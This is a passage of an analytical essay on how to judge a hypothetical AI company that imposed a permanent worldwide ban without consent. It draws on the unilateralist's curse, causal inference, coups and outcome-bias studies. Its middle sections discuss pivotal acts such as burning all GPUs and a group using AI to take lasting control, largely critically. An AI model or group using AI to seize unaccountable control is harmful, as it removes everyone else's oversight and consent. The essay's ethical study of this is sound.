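Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit projects on this scale, but that AI companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole. He thinks this would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In 2025, he wrote that we had none of this.

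Collective consent allows a majority to accept a danger on behalf of a minority. In ordinary politics, the losers put up with this partly because they may win a later vote. Winning a later vote would not let them undo a permanent arrangement, so it should need a much larger majority than a new tax does.

As another route, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Very few people would sit in it, so it would not give each person a say, but its members would at least not be judging their own company's plan.

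### The most optimistic of five

Deciding together also reduces mistakes. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Each member estimates how good the act would be, and some estimates are too high. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

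Suppose that five companies could each impose a ban, and that the ban would be a mistake. Each company considers it carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one imposes the ban, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. With ten companies, the chance is 65%.

If the companies agreed to act only when at least three of the five were in favour, the chance of making the mistake would fall below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would make the mistake almost impossible, but they would also miss good opportunities. If the ban were a good idea and each company had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them blocked it. The same problem would be far worse if eight billion people each had a veto.

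These figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently. Companies that read the same research and hire each other's staff will often be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the chance of a mistaken ban would stay at 10% however many companies voted.

The curse is worse when the options are nearly tied, as they are in the lab case, where the ban is two points worse than the talks. If five companies estimate this difference with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, each has about a 34% chance of thinking the ban is better, and there is an 88% chance that at least one of them does. On average, the company that rates the ban highest will believe it is almost four points better.

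A judge should therefore give little weight to the directors' confidence, because a board without it would not have acted. The judge would learn more by finding out who else could have imposed the ban and decided not to. If four other companies had studied a similar plan and rejected it, that would be strong evidence against the directors' plan. Companies that never had the machines to do it provide no such evidence. The directors could have asked the other companies themselves.

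Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own estimates suggest. This advice is hard to accept for a dissenter who happens to be right, such as an employee wondering whether to expose a dangerous project. It is much easier to accept when the act is permanent but they could still act later if they wait.

### Burning the chips

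Some AI researchers think that somebody will have to act alone anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, expects that once several groups can build it, one of them will eventually get it wrong. He argues for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents this. His usual example, which he doesn't mean as a working plan, is to burn all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He says he chose a frightening example to be frank, because it is easy to overlook how frightening vague proposals are too.

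The ban in the lab case is a pivotal act that worked.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agrees that artificial general intelligence could cause human extinction and that a single careless project would be enough. But in 2022 he argued that this does not mean the first group to build a safe system should shut down all the others by force. That group could instead show governments and other influential outsiders what its systems can do, and help them regulate the technology.

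Critch also argued that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Companies that suspect a competitor of planning to destroy their hardware will hurry and take more risks. Inside the company with the plan, people will distrust each other, and once they have the machine they will feel pressure to use it. Critch accepts that humanity may need ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

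His critics replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though that danger is easier to understand and far less money is at stake. They thought one group acting alone was much more likely to succeed than the world's governments together, even allowing for the harm done by planning to act alone. Others wondered what the group would do the next day, when every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. The group would then have to defeat the world's armies or become a world government itself.

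Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, accepts that a small group will probably have to act, but limits what it may decide. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since we don't have one, he writes, preventing the catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". That group should remove the immediate danger and then pass the larger questions to a healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. He argues that locking in the values of any one society would be a tragedy, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done it 2,000 years ago.

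A commenter on the essay favoured agreements between states and argued that they can be reached faster than people think. The ideas behind nuclear deterrence took shape around 1960, and the United States and the Soviet Union had an arms control agreement by 1972. New START, a later treaty, took about two years. Another participant replied that there might be only one to five years between the first AI that matches top scientists and AI that no scientist can keep up with.

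The ban fails Soares's test because it is permanent. A ban that lapsed unless governments renewed it would have left the lasting decision to other people. Soares also takes comfort in the idea that anyone competent enough to build a safe AGI would probably want to hand the power back. The unilateralist's curse makes this less comforting, because the group that acts first is likely to be the one that thinks most highly of its own plan.

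### Who elected the companies?

By late 2026, people were making similar complaints about real AI companies. These companies were racing to build the technology that the ban in the lab case would forbid, though they had not imposed such a ban themselves.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely. According to Rost, the statement has more than 133,000 signatories. It requires both conditions, so good odds alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition.

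On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, but he also said the company was doing its best.

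Coxon objected to who was making the decision as well as to the danger. In Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble" that people should not settle in a company's internal chat. He thought anyone who took it should first be far more certain that no safer path existed.

When an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him, he answered "No one". Bolt (2026) defends that answer in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, arguing that the market, rather than a vote, should decide. But customers cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, just as the parents in the wedding example could not.

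In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He proposed slowing down, letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and coordinating with governments. He told CBS that some combination of democratically elected governments might share in governing the technology, but that this would take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the interview and objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all. It adds that Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles for its AI model, Claude, but that the company alone decides what to do with such advice.

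Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it down. That is a good reason to have someone else enforce the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* argues that the Congress elected in November 2026 has a mandate for stronger oversight. An American law would be an improvement, because Congress can supervise American companies and change its mind later, but Congress could not accept a risk on behalf of people in India.

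### Someone worse would have done it

The companies' main defence is that staying out would leave the field to others. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would forgo its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, a process he calls a race to the top. He also rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice, because he thinks the people building it can lower the chance of disaster.

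This is a serious argument, and an example with invented numbers shows what has to be true for it to work. Suppose that a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival has a 20% chance, and the rival will certainly go ahead. If the careful company builds first because its risk is lower, and the rival then builds too, the world has to survive both systems. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% if only the careless company had built.

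The careful company therefore has to stop its rival or make it safer. Stopping it would bring the total risk down to 10%, but the company would then be acting much like the directors in the lab case. If it relies on influence, it has to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% to break even. Amodei offers some evidence of influence. He asks recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that after a few do, the companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blogger's reply, argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence.

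In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could say that someone worse would otherwise get there first, and each added another competitor to the race. Sharma and Monalisa observe that every company can think of itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. Häggström adds that explaining why the companies act this way does not excuse their behavior.

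One test of the defence is whether the company would stop if everyone else did. If its rivals are the only reason for going on, it should say yes. In a reply, the same blogger asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely as reasons to continue, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Those reasons would still apply without any rivals. So the defence is partly that the gamble is a good one, which brings back the question of who may take it for everybody.

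Williams, who held that a trustee may not gamble with infants' money even if he wins, also described a chemist, George, who badly needs work. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams did not think this settled whether George should take the job. George would at least slow the research by taking it, and a company at the front of the race cannot easily claim the same.

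The directors of the lab company have the weakest version of this defence, because the table of odds already includes the danger from rivals. Negotiating carried a 20% chance of catastrophe partly because a rival might lose control of a superintelligence, so anyone who cites the rivals again as an extra reason for the ban counts that danger twice.

### When there is no time to ask

Even so, requiring a mandate in every situation would be absurd. If a house is on fire and the owner is away, a neighbour may break down the door. Firefighters may even have to pull down a house that hasn't caught fire to save the rest of the street.

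In these cases there is no time to ask, and almost anyone who understood the situation would agree that somebody had to act. The firefighters also don't keep the land afterwards. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand, so a judge should be suspicious of an emergency measure with no end date.

When a company says that it acted in an emergency, the judge should ask these questions:

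- Was the danger so close that no government could have dealt with it in time?
- Was acting better than the alternatives by more than the likely error in the estimates?
- Did competent people outside the company agree?
- Did the company do only what the emergency required, and can other people now undo it?
- Did it tell everyone what it had done as soon as it safely could?

The directors in the lab case do badly. They feared that a rival would *eventually* build a superintelligence, and they could have negotiated, which had a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. They also chose a permanent solution to a problem that might have been temporary.

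Suppose instead that a rival will switch on a system on Friday, and that independent engineers think it has an 80% chance of killing everyone. The directors call several governments, which don't believe them. The directors can block the system, but doing so carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. They block it, publish their evidence, and hand the controls to an international body within a year. Hardly anyone would think that they should have let the rival switch the system on.

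These directors would still have acted without a mandate. The emergency excuses them for blocking one system but gives them no authority over anything else, and they owe everyone an explanation. Whether people could give them that authority afterwards, by approving of what they did, is a separate question about what to do next.

A judge can also consider whether the directors tried to ask for permission. Directors who rang governments and got no help did what they could. But if the directors had months to ask and told nobody because they expected people to refuse, they knew they did not have permission.

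## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Whatever permission the directors should have asked for, ten good years have followed the ban, and their defenders will say that it left the world better off. They are comparing those years with what would have happened if the directors had negotiated, but nobody has seen that alternative.

A good result can easily be worse than the alternative. Suppose people found the permanent rule more oppressive than the directors expected, so that the world ten years on is worth 85 instead of 100. It would still be a good place to live, and most people would probably call the ban a success. But if the talks would have succeeded, they would have produced a world worth 90. In that case the gamble made the world slightly worse, and people could not discover this just by observing the world they live in.

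### The result nobody sees

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. He imagined a set of "units", such as pupils or plots of land, and supposed that each unit has two possible results. Y_t(u) is what would happen to unit u under some treatment t, and Y_c(u) is what would happen to the same unit under an alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

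Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

A unit gets either the treatment or the control, so we see only one of its two possible outcomes. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we can test her at the end, but we will never know what she would have scored if she had spent that year on the old one.

Holland still thought we could know what causes what. When I flick a switch and the light comes on, I am fairly sure that the switch did it, because the room was dark a moment ago and would presumably have stayed dark. This assumes that the room would look the same with the switch off whenever I checked, and that trying one setting doesn't affect what happens when I try the other. Both assumptions are plausible for lights. Neither holds for the ban, because ten years of technical progress have changed the company's rivals, and nobody can switch off a permanent ban to see how negotiating would go.

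Statisticians also solve this problem by giving the treatment to some units and the alternative to others, then comparing the averages. That method doesn't work here because the directors' ban applied to the whole planet, so there was no second unit for comparison.

Holland also pointed out that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. "The ban worked" is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative, and how well the ban worked depends heavily on which alternative they name.

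### 28 points, or 21, or 8

Before the vote, the ban was worth 70 and the talks 72. The ban then succeeded and delivered 100, while the talks never happened and are still valued at the estimated 72. The defenders compare 100 with 72, which makes the gamble look 28 points better, although it was two points worse when the directors chose it.

The subtraction is right, but 28 is only the average gain in the 70% of cases where the ban works. In the other 30%, the world loses the 72 points the talks would have brought on average. The ban's expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 28 − 0.3 × 72 = −2, the original two-point disadvantage. Learning that the ban succeeded tells the judge which outcome occurred, but it doesn't make the bet any better.

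The 28-point gain is an average of two possible gains, 10 points and 100 points. If the two options succeed or fail independently, there is an 80% chance that the real gain was 10.

But whether a ban works and whether talks work probably wouldn't be independent, because both depend partly on the same things, such as how close the rivals are to a superintelligence and how hard such systems are to control. Suppose the directors might have been in either of two kinds of world and couldn't tell which.

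| Kind of world | Chance | Ban succeeds | Talks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Hard | 40% | 32.5% | 57.5% |

The overall chances are the same as before, 70% for the ban and 80% for the talks, so the directors' choice was as good or bad as before. But the ban's success is now evidence that the world was easy. In 57% of all cases the world is easy and the ban succeeds, and in 13% the world is hard and the ban succeeds. Once the ban has succeeded, the chance that the world was easy therefore rises from 60% to 57 out of 70, or about 81%. Talks nearly always succeed in an easy world, so the chance that they would have succeeded also rises, from 80% to about 88%, and their value rises from 72 to about 79. The gain from the gamble falls from 28 to about 21.

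So the ban's success is also some evidence that the option the directors rejected would have gone well. Similarly, when a surgeon's patient recovers from a risky operation, the recovery is some evidence that the patient was strong enough to get better without it.

The same reasoning helps the directors who failed. Their failure suggests that conditions were hard and that talks would often have collapsed too, so the talks they turned down were worth about 55, not 72. A judge who lowers the estimate of the successful board's gain should also lower the estimate of the other board's loss.

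Nobody can observe how closely the success of one option is linked to the success of the other, but the original odds limit how much this matters. If the talks would have succeeded whenever the ban did, the gain is exactly ten points. If the talks would have failed in as many of the ban's successes as the odds allow, the average gain is about 36 points, which is the maximum.

The gain also depends on the alternative it is measured against. Testing the control method before choosing had an expected value of 86, if the test was reliable and the delay did no harm.

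| Alternative to the ban | Worth before the vote | Worth once the ban has succeeded | Apparent gain from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating, with independent chances | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| Negotiating, with easy and hard worlds | 72 | 79 | 21 |
| Testing first, with independent chances | 86 | 92 | 8 |

The figure for testing first rises to 92 because an untested ban that works probably used a sound method, which would have passed the test. A defender who wants the ban's benefit to look large will compare it with the talks, or make it look even larger by comparing it with doing nothing while a rival destroys the world. The judge should compare the ban with the best option the directors had.

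### What one success says about the directors

The good result may be some evidence that the directors are good at choosing gambles. Suppose that sound boards succeed in 90% of their gambles and reckless ones in 60%, and that before the result the judge thought this board equally likely to be either. Of 200 such boards, 100 would be sound, with 90 successes, and 100 would be reckless, with 60 successes. Sound boards would account for 90 of the 150 successes, so the judge should now be 60% confident that this board was sound.

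Such a spectacular success raises the chance that the board was sound only slightly, because reckless boards usually succeed too. A failure would have been much more informative. Only ten of the sound boards fail, compared with 40 of the reckless ones, so after a failure the chance that the board was sound drops to 20%.

A long run of successes would largely settle the matter. The judge could be 88% confident after five in a row and more than 95% confident after eight. We learn to trust surgeons and pilots this way. But nobody imposes eight permanent worldwide bans, and if someone did, we would learn little from the later ones because the first would already have changed the world.

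How the directors decided is usually better evidence than the outcome. Suppose the board skipped a cheap safety test, which sound boards do 10% of the time and reckless boards 50% of the time. The judge should be about 17% confident that the board was sound, and learning that the ban succeeded should raise that only to 23%.

### When failure would leave no judge

In the cases so far, someone would have been alive to judge the gamble whether it succeeded or failed. But if a failed ban would have killed everyone, anyone who later judges it will be looking back on a success. Does that success still count as evidence?

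People who study natural disasters have the same problem. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) discusses the impact that probably caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, an extinction that cleared the way for mammals and eventually for us. Only impactors in a narrow range would have led to human beings at about this time, so anyone who studies the craters is studying a history that produced people. The paper uses a toy model to argue that we therefore tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

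To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a disaster strikes half of all planets with life, and astronomers later appear on one in ten of the planets it strikes and on every planet it misses. Out of 200 planets, 10 struck planets and 100 spared ones have astronomers, so only 9% of the planets with astronomers have the disaster in their past. The histories that nobody could be around to find are the "shadow" in the title of *Anthropic shadow*. *Anthropic shadow* argues on these grounds that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from observing them.

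This suggests that the directors' success is no evidence of whether the board was sound or reckless. The judge was bound to see a success either way, so the chance that the board was sound should stay at 50%.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that these unobservable histories bias our estimates in the way survivorship does. Counting judges shows why somebody might doubt the claim. If a hundred worlds have sound boards and a hundred have reckless ones, people survive in 90 of the sound worlds and 60 of the reckless ones. Every surviving judge sees a success, but 60% of them live in worlds with sound boards. On this reasoning, the judge's own existence is evidence, just as the success was. John Leslie made a similar point about a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not wonder about this if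 they had hit him, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

Defenders of the shadow can object that there may be only one world, in which case the judge is not a random pick from 150 surviving judges. They can also ask where the 50% came from. If the judge based it on the kinds of company that survivors tend to look back on, it already accounts for survival, and adjusting for survival again would be double counting. If the judge based it on something unconnected, such as how often boards in ordinary industries turn out to be reckless, the calculation still needs to account for survival.

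The head count seems the better argument, but after one gamble the two estimates are 50% and 60%, a difference that would rarely change a verdict. After ten successful gambles by the same kind of board, they would be 50% and 98%.

Both sides can be partly right. A judge would be making the astronomers' mistake if they noticed that no surviving world has ever suffered a fatal failure and concluded that such gambles never fail, but not if they only asked which kind of board is more likely given that everyone is still here.

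Evidence that doesn't depend on survival avoids the dispute. When physicists planned heavy-ion collisions at Brookhaven, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the planet or even the universe. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that Earth's long survival is weak evidence that cosmic disasters are rare, because observers could only find that their planet had survived. The paper uses Earth's formation date instead. If disasters regularly destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had happened, but Earth formed fairly late. This implies that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once per billion years.

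Near-disasters are also useful because people survive to report them. A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thinks the shadow is a weak argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes because, as far as scientists can tell, few if any came close to causing total extinction. The commenter still doubts that past survival is much evidence about new kinds of catastrophe. The equivalent for the ban would be a record of how often the enforcement systems nearly got out of control.

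### Coups as comparison cases

A judge who can't rerun history can look for similar cases. Military coups are among the closest, because a small group takes power without permission, says that it had to act to prevent something worse, and imposes the result on everybody. Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, counts 232 successful coups in 94 states since 1950, about a quarter of them against democratically elected governments.

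Meyersson notices that supporters of a coup often defend it by describing an extreme alternative. They say that Chile would have become another Cuba if General Pinochet had not overthrown President Allende in 1973, or that Islamists would have set up a dictatorship in Algeria if the army had not annulled the elections in 1992. These claims might be true, but the people making them chose the alternative that makes the coup look best.

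He compares successful coups with failed attempts instead of imagining what would have happened without the coup. Countries where officers try to seize power are often in trouble already, so comparing them with peaceful countries would make the coup look worse than it was. Countries where officers tried and failed are much more similar, and small accidents often decide which attempts succeed. In Spain in 1981, the plotters gave up soon after the king denounced them in public, and one of them supposedly said, "The next time, cut the King's phone line!" Such luck makes failed attempts a better guide to what would have happened without a successful coup, even though it also makes the plotters hard to judge.

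Meyersson found that a successful coup in a more democratic country lowered annual growth in income per person by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points over the following decade, which would leave people about a tenth poorer than without the coup. In more autocratic countries the estimated effects were smaller, positive and imprecise. The comparison isn't perfect, because successful plotters may differ from failed ones in ways that also affect the economy. Growth is also only one of the things people want from a government.

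Whether coups lead to democracy is more controversial. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships were followed by democracy within two years, and between 1990 and 2015, 40% were. But these figures don't show whether the coups caused the transitions, because some of those dictatorships would have become democracies anyway, and coups became rarer just as foreign donors began to insist on elections.

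Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, stress that the vast majority of coups do not happen in democracies, and they found that coups make a transition to democracy notably more likely. Other researchers doubt this, and much of the disagreement is about which years to compare with the years just after a coup. A comparison with other years in the same country shows a positive link between coups and democracy since 1990, but a comparison only with other years under the same regime shows a link too weak to distinguish from chance. The regime comparison controls for differences between, say, a military junta and a one-party state. But it can't use a dictatorship that began with a coup and lasted only a year or two, because that regime has no years without a recent coup. This excludes Niger's junta of 2010, which soon held free elections.

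Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, suggest that the answer depends on whether the public was already protesting. They studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2019, using a scale from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. They checked the exact dates of coups, protest campaigns and political changes to avoid mistaking a coup that followed a reform for its cause. Political change occurred in 25% of cases in the year of a coup or the two years after it, compared with 6% of other cases, and was about equally likely to be toward democracy or autocracy.

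The direction of the change depended heavily on the protests. Among countries that were not already democracies, a successful coup without a large nonviolent campaign was associated with a fall of about one point on the scale in the first year. A successful coup with such a campaign was associated with a rise of about 1.7 points, but a campaign without any coup was associated with a rise of about 1.1. So most of the improvement after a coup with protests may be due to the protesters. In Portugal in 1974, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship did not set out to create a democracy, and many people feared that they would set up a Marxist dictatorship instead. Large demonstrations helped the moderates win.

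The pattern is a poor guide to the lab case, but if it applies at all, it counts against the directors, because no public movement was demanding their ban. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, fewer than half of coup leaders last two years and fewer than a quarter last six. Bad coups therefore tend to end, and the pattern comes from cases in which somebody could usually remove the people who seized power. A permanent ban has no such remedy, so its bad outcomes could be much worse than those of the average coup.

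Some political scientists have found that nonviolent revolutions succeed more often than violent ones, which would support Nagel's remark that peaceful reform might have worked in America. But an average only describes the typical case, and revolutionaries can argue that theirs is not typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* entry raises the question of whether there are exceptions and whether anyone could identify them beforehand. It also contrasts the American colonists, who had learned to organize and lead in their legislatures, with the rival factions and mutinous soldiers who fought over the early Russian Revolution. A judge who has the American case in mind will consider revolutions safer than one who has the Russian case in mind.

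### Forecasts and near misses

If there are no good comparison cases, the judge can look for predictions made before the vote. The most useful forecasts cover both options. Suppose twenty experts outside the company had estimated the chance of catastrophe if it imposed a ban and if it negotiated. Nobody could check their estimates for the talks, but the judge could check how well they had predicted other things and trust them accordingly.

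The wording of the question can affect the estimate. An expert who is asked how talks would go "if the company negotiates" may reason that the company would negotiate only if its rivals seemed friendly. Her estimate would then be too optimistic for a company that negotiated despite having hostile rivals. A better question is how talks would go if the directors decided by coin toss and the result was to negotiate.

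Some predictions about the talks depend on facts that investigators can still check. If the directors expected a rival to have a superintelligence within two years, engineers could examine the rival's abandoned systems to see how close it was. This is the best chance of finding out whether the world was easy or hard. The ban gained about 14 points on average in an easy world, where the talks were worth about 86, and about 48 in a hard world, where they were worth about 52. The judge should ask for this evidence early, since the company may have destroyed it while enforcing the ban.

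Near misses can show how lucky a success was. Suppose the enforcement systems began to malfunction five times in ten years, and each time an engineer happened to notice. If each episode had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe was 41%. People who say that nuclear deterrence worked have to account for near misses too. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

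It is hard to say how close a near miss came to disaster. Petrov's superiors, for example, might have waited for confirmation even if he had believed the warning. A company also decides which near misses to record, so an empty log could mean that the system was safe or that the company wasn't looking. The judge should therefore ask who had to report problems and what happened to people who did.

A single worldwide gamble leaves less of this evidence than almost any other decision. The ban covers every country, so there is none outside it to compare with the rest. If the directors planned it in secret, few outsiders could have made forecasts, and the people on trial hold the best records of near misses. The judge may have to report that the ban probably achieved more than the talks would have, that the gain was more likely ten points than a hundred, and that nobody can narrow the estimate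 much further.

### The very long run

Ten years is also a very short time to judge something permanent. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what the total consequences of our actions are. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a compassionate whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, but if results over all time decide what was right, he should have killed her. Small acts affect who meets whom and which children are born, so nearly everything we do has enormous effects, good and bad, that nobody can trace.

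Lenman thought this was a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. The usual answer is that unknown effects cancel out. In 2016 Hilary Greaves accepted this answer for cases of what she called simple cluelessness. Helping an old man across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might leaving him on the pavement, and we have no reason to think either more likely, so we can ignore the possibility when we decide.

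It still matters for claims about how things turned out. Suppose that the values in the lab case cover only the first few decades, that the ban beat the talks by 21 points over that time, and that the unseen difference afterwards follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 500 points. The best estimate of the ban's total gain is still 21 points, but the chance that the ban turned out better than the talks is only about 52%, which is too low to support the claim that history has vindicated the directors.

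Greaves thought cases of complex cluelessness were harder, because we have definite reasons to expect large long-term effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Her examples include giving to charities that save lives in poor countries, which may affect population growth and much else for generations. The ban is surely such a case, since its long-term effects do not obviously cancel out. It may prevent a disaster centuries from now, but it may also prevent superintelligence from curing diseases, and future companies will learn from it that they can rule the world and be thanked for it.

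If this is right, it weakens the case for condemning the directors by their results as much as the case for vindicating them that way. A critic can't show that the world would have been better in the end if the directors had negotiated. The two-point difference between the options also looks very fragile, since a slight change in anyone's view of the far future could reverse it.

Extinction is a partial exception. If the ban had killed everyone, no later good effects could have made up for it, and a judge who thinks the future is likely to be good on balance can be confident that this would have been a terrible loss. So the charge that the directors added ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe is easier to defend than the charge that they chose the option with the lower expected value.

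Other complaints don't depend on the far future. We can know that the directors risked other people's lives without asking them even if we can't predict what will happen in the year 5000. If cluelessness excused that, it would also excuse every drunk driver, since any crash might have prevented something worse.

People who don't know how a rule will work out over centuries also have a strong reason to keep the power to change it, because they or their descendants will learn things that nobody knows now.

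## Avoiding known errors in judging by results

The judge has known throughout that the ban succeeded, and that knowledge can distort every step. Outcome bias is the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well, even when the judge has all the information the decider had. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was always likely.

Small distortions matter here because the ban's 70% chance of success was only two percentage points below what it needed to match the talks. If ten good years lead the judge to put that chance at 75%, the directors will appear to have made the better bet.

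### The same operation, rated twice

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told 20 students about a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Each student read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died, separated by other cases in a list of 15. They rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although both versions gave the same 8% risk.

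The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated the successful decisions higher.

In another experiment, 40 students judged gambles such as a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the same choice about ten points higher when it paid off, and about five points higher when the rejected option would have paid badly. A judge who discovers that the talks would have collapsed may therefore think better of the directors' reasoning, though nobody on the board could have known that they would.

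In the experiment closest to the lab case, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. After two wins, 18 participants became more willing to let the other student decide for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

Some of them trusted the worse decision-maker. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck whose mix of colours nobody knew, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card and much less sense after a red one, so the loser had chosen better than the winner. People who judge this way might well put a board that got lucky in charge of something else.

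*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. When a physician had decided to operate, people rated the decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers, was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

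Most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the successful decision higher (1.71 versus 0.96). A judge who wants to ignore the outcome may therefore have to defend that rule to the public before applying it.

Neither study included people who never learned the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from success making a decision look better and how much from failure making it look worse. Only the first effect would lead people to judge the successful directors too favorably.

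### Near misses that look like successes

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to evaluate the manager of a fictional spacecraft mission. He had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way and survived. In a third, the spacecraft was facing the wrong way and was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the loss.

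The escape should have counted against him, because it proved that the flaw was real. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who had learned of near misses went on to take bigger risks. Many people would likewise take five near misses with the enforcement systems as evidence that the engineers were good. The judge should list the near misses separately and ask what would have happened in each case if nobody had noticed.

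### Two mothers

In everyday life, people usually see only one outcome of an action. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery tested whether people still judge by results when they see two outcomes.

A mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves for five minutes, believing he will wait. In one version, the mother, Anna, comes back to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers still standing there. One group of 196 people read about only one of the mothers, while another group of 95 read about both.

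| Judgment | Effect of the result (d), one mother | Effect of the result (d), both mothers | Gave both mothers the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was to leave him | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she is | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

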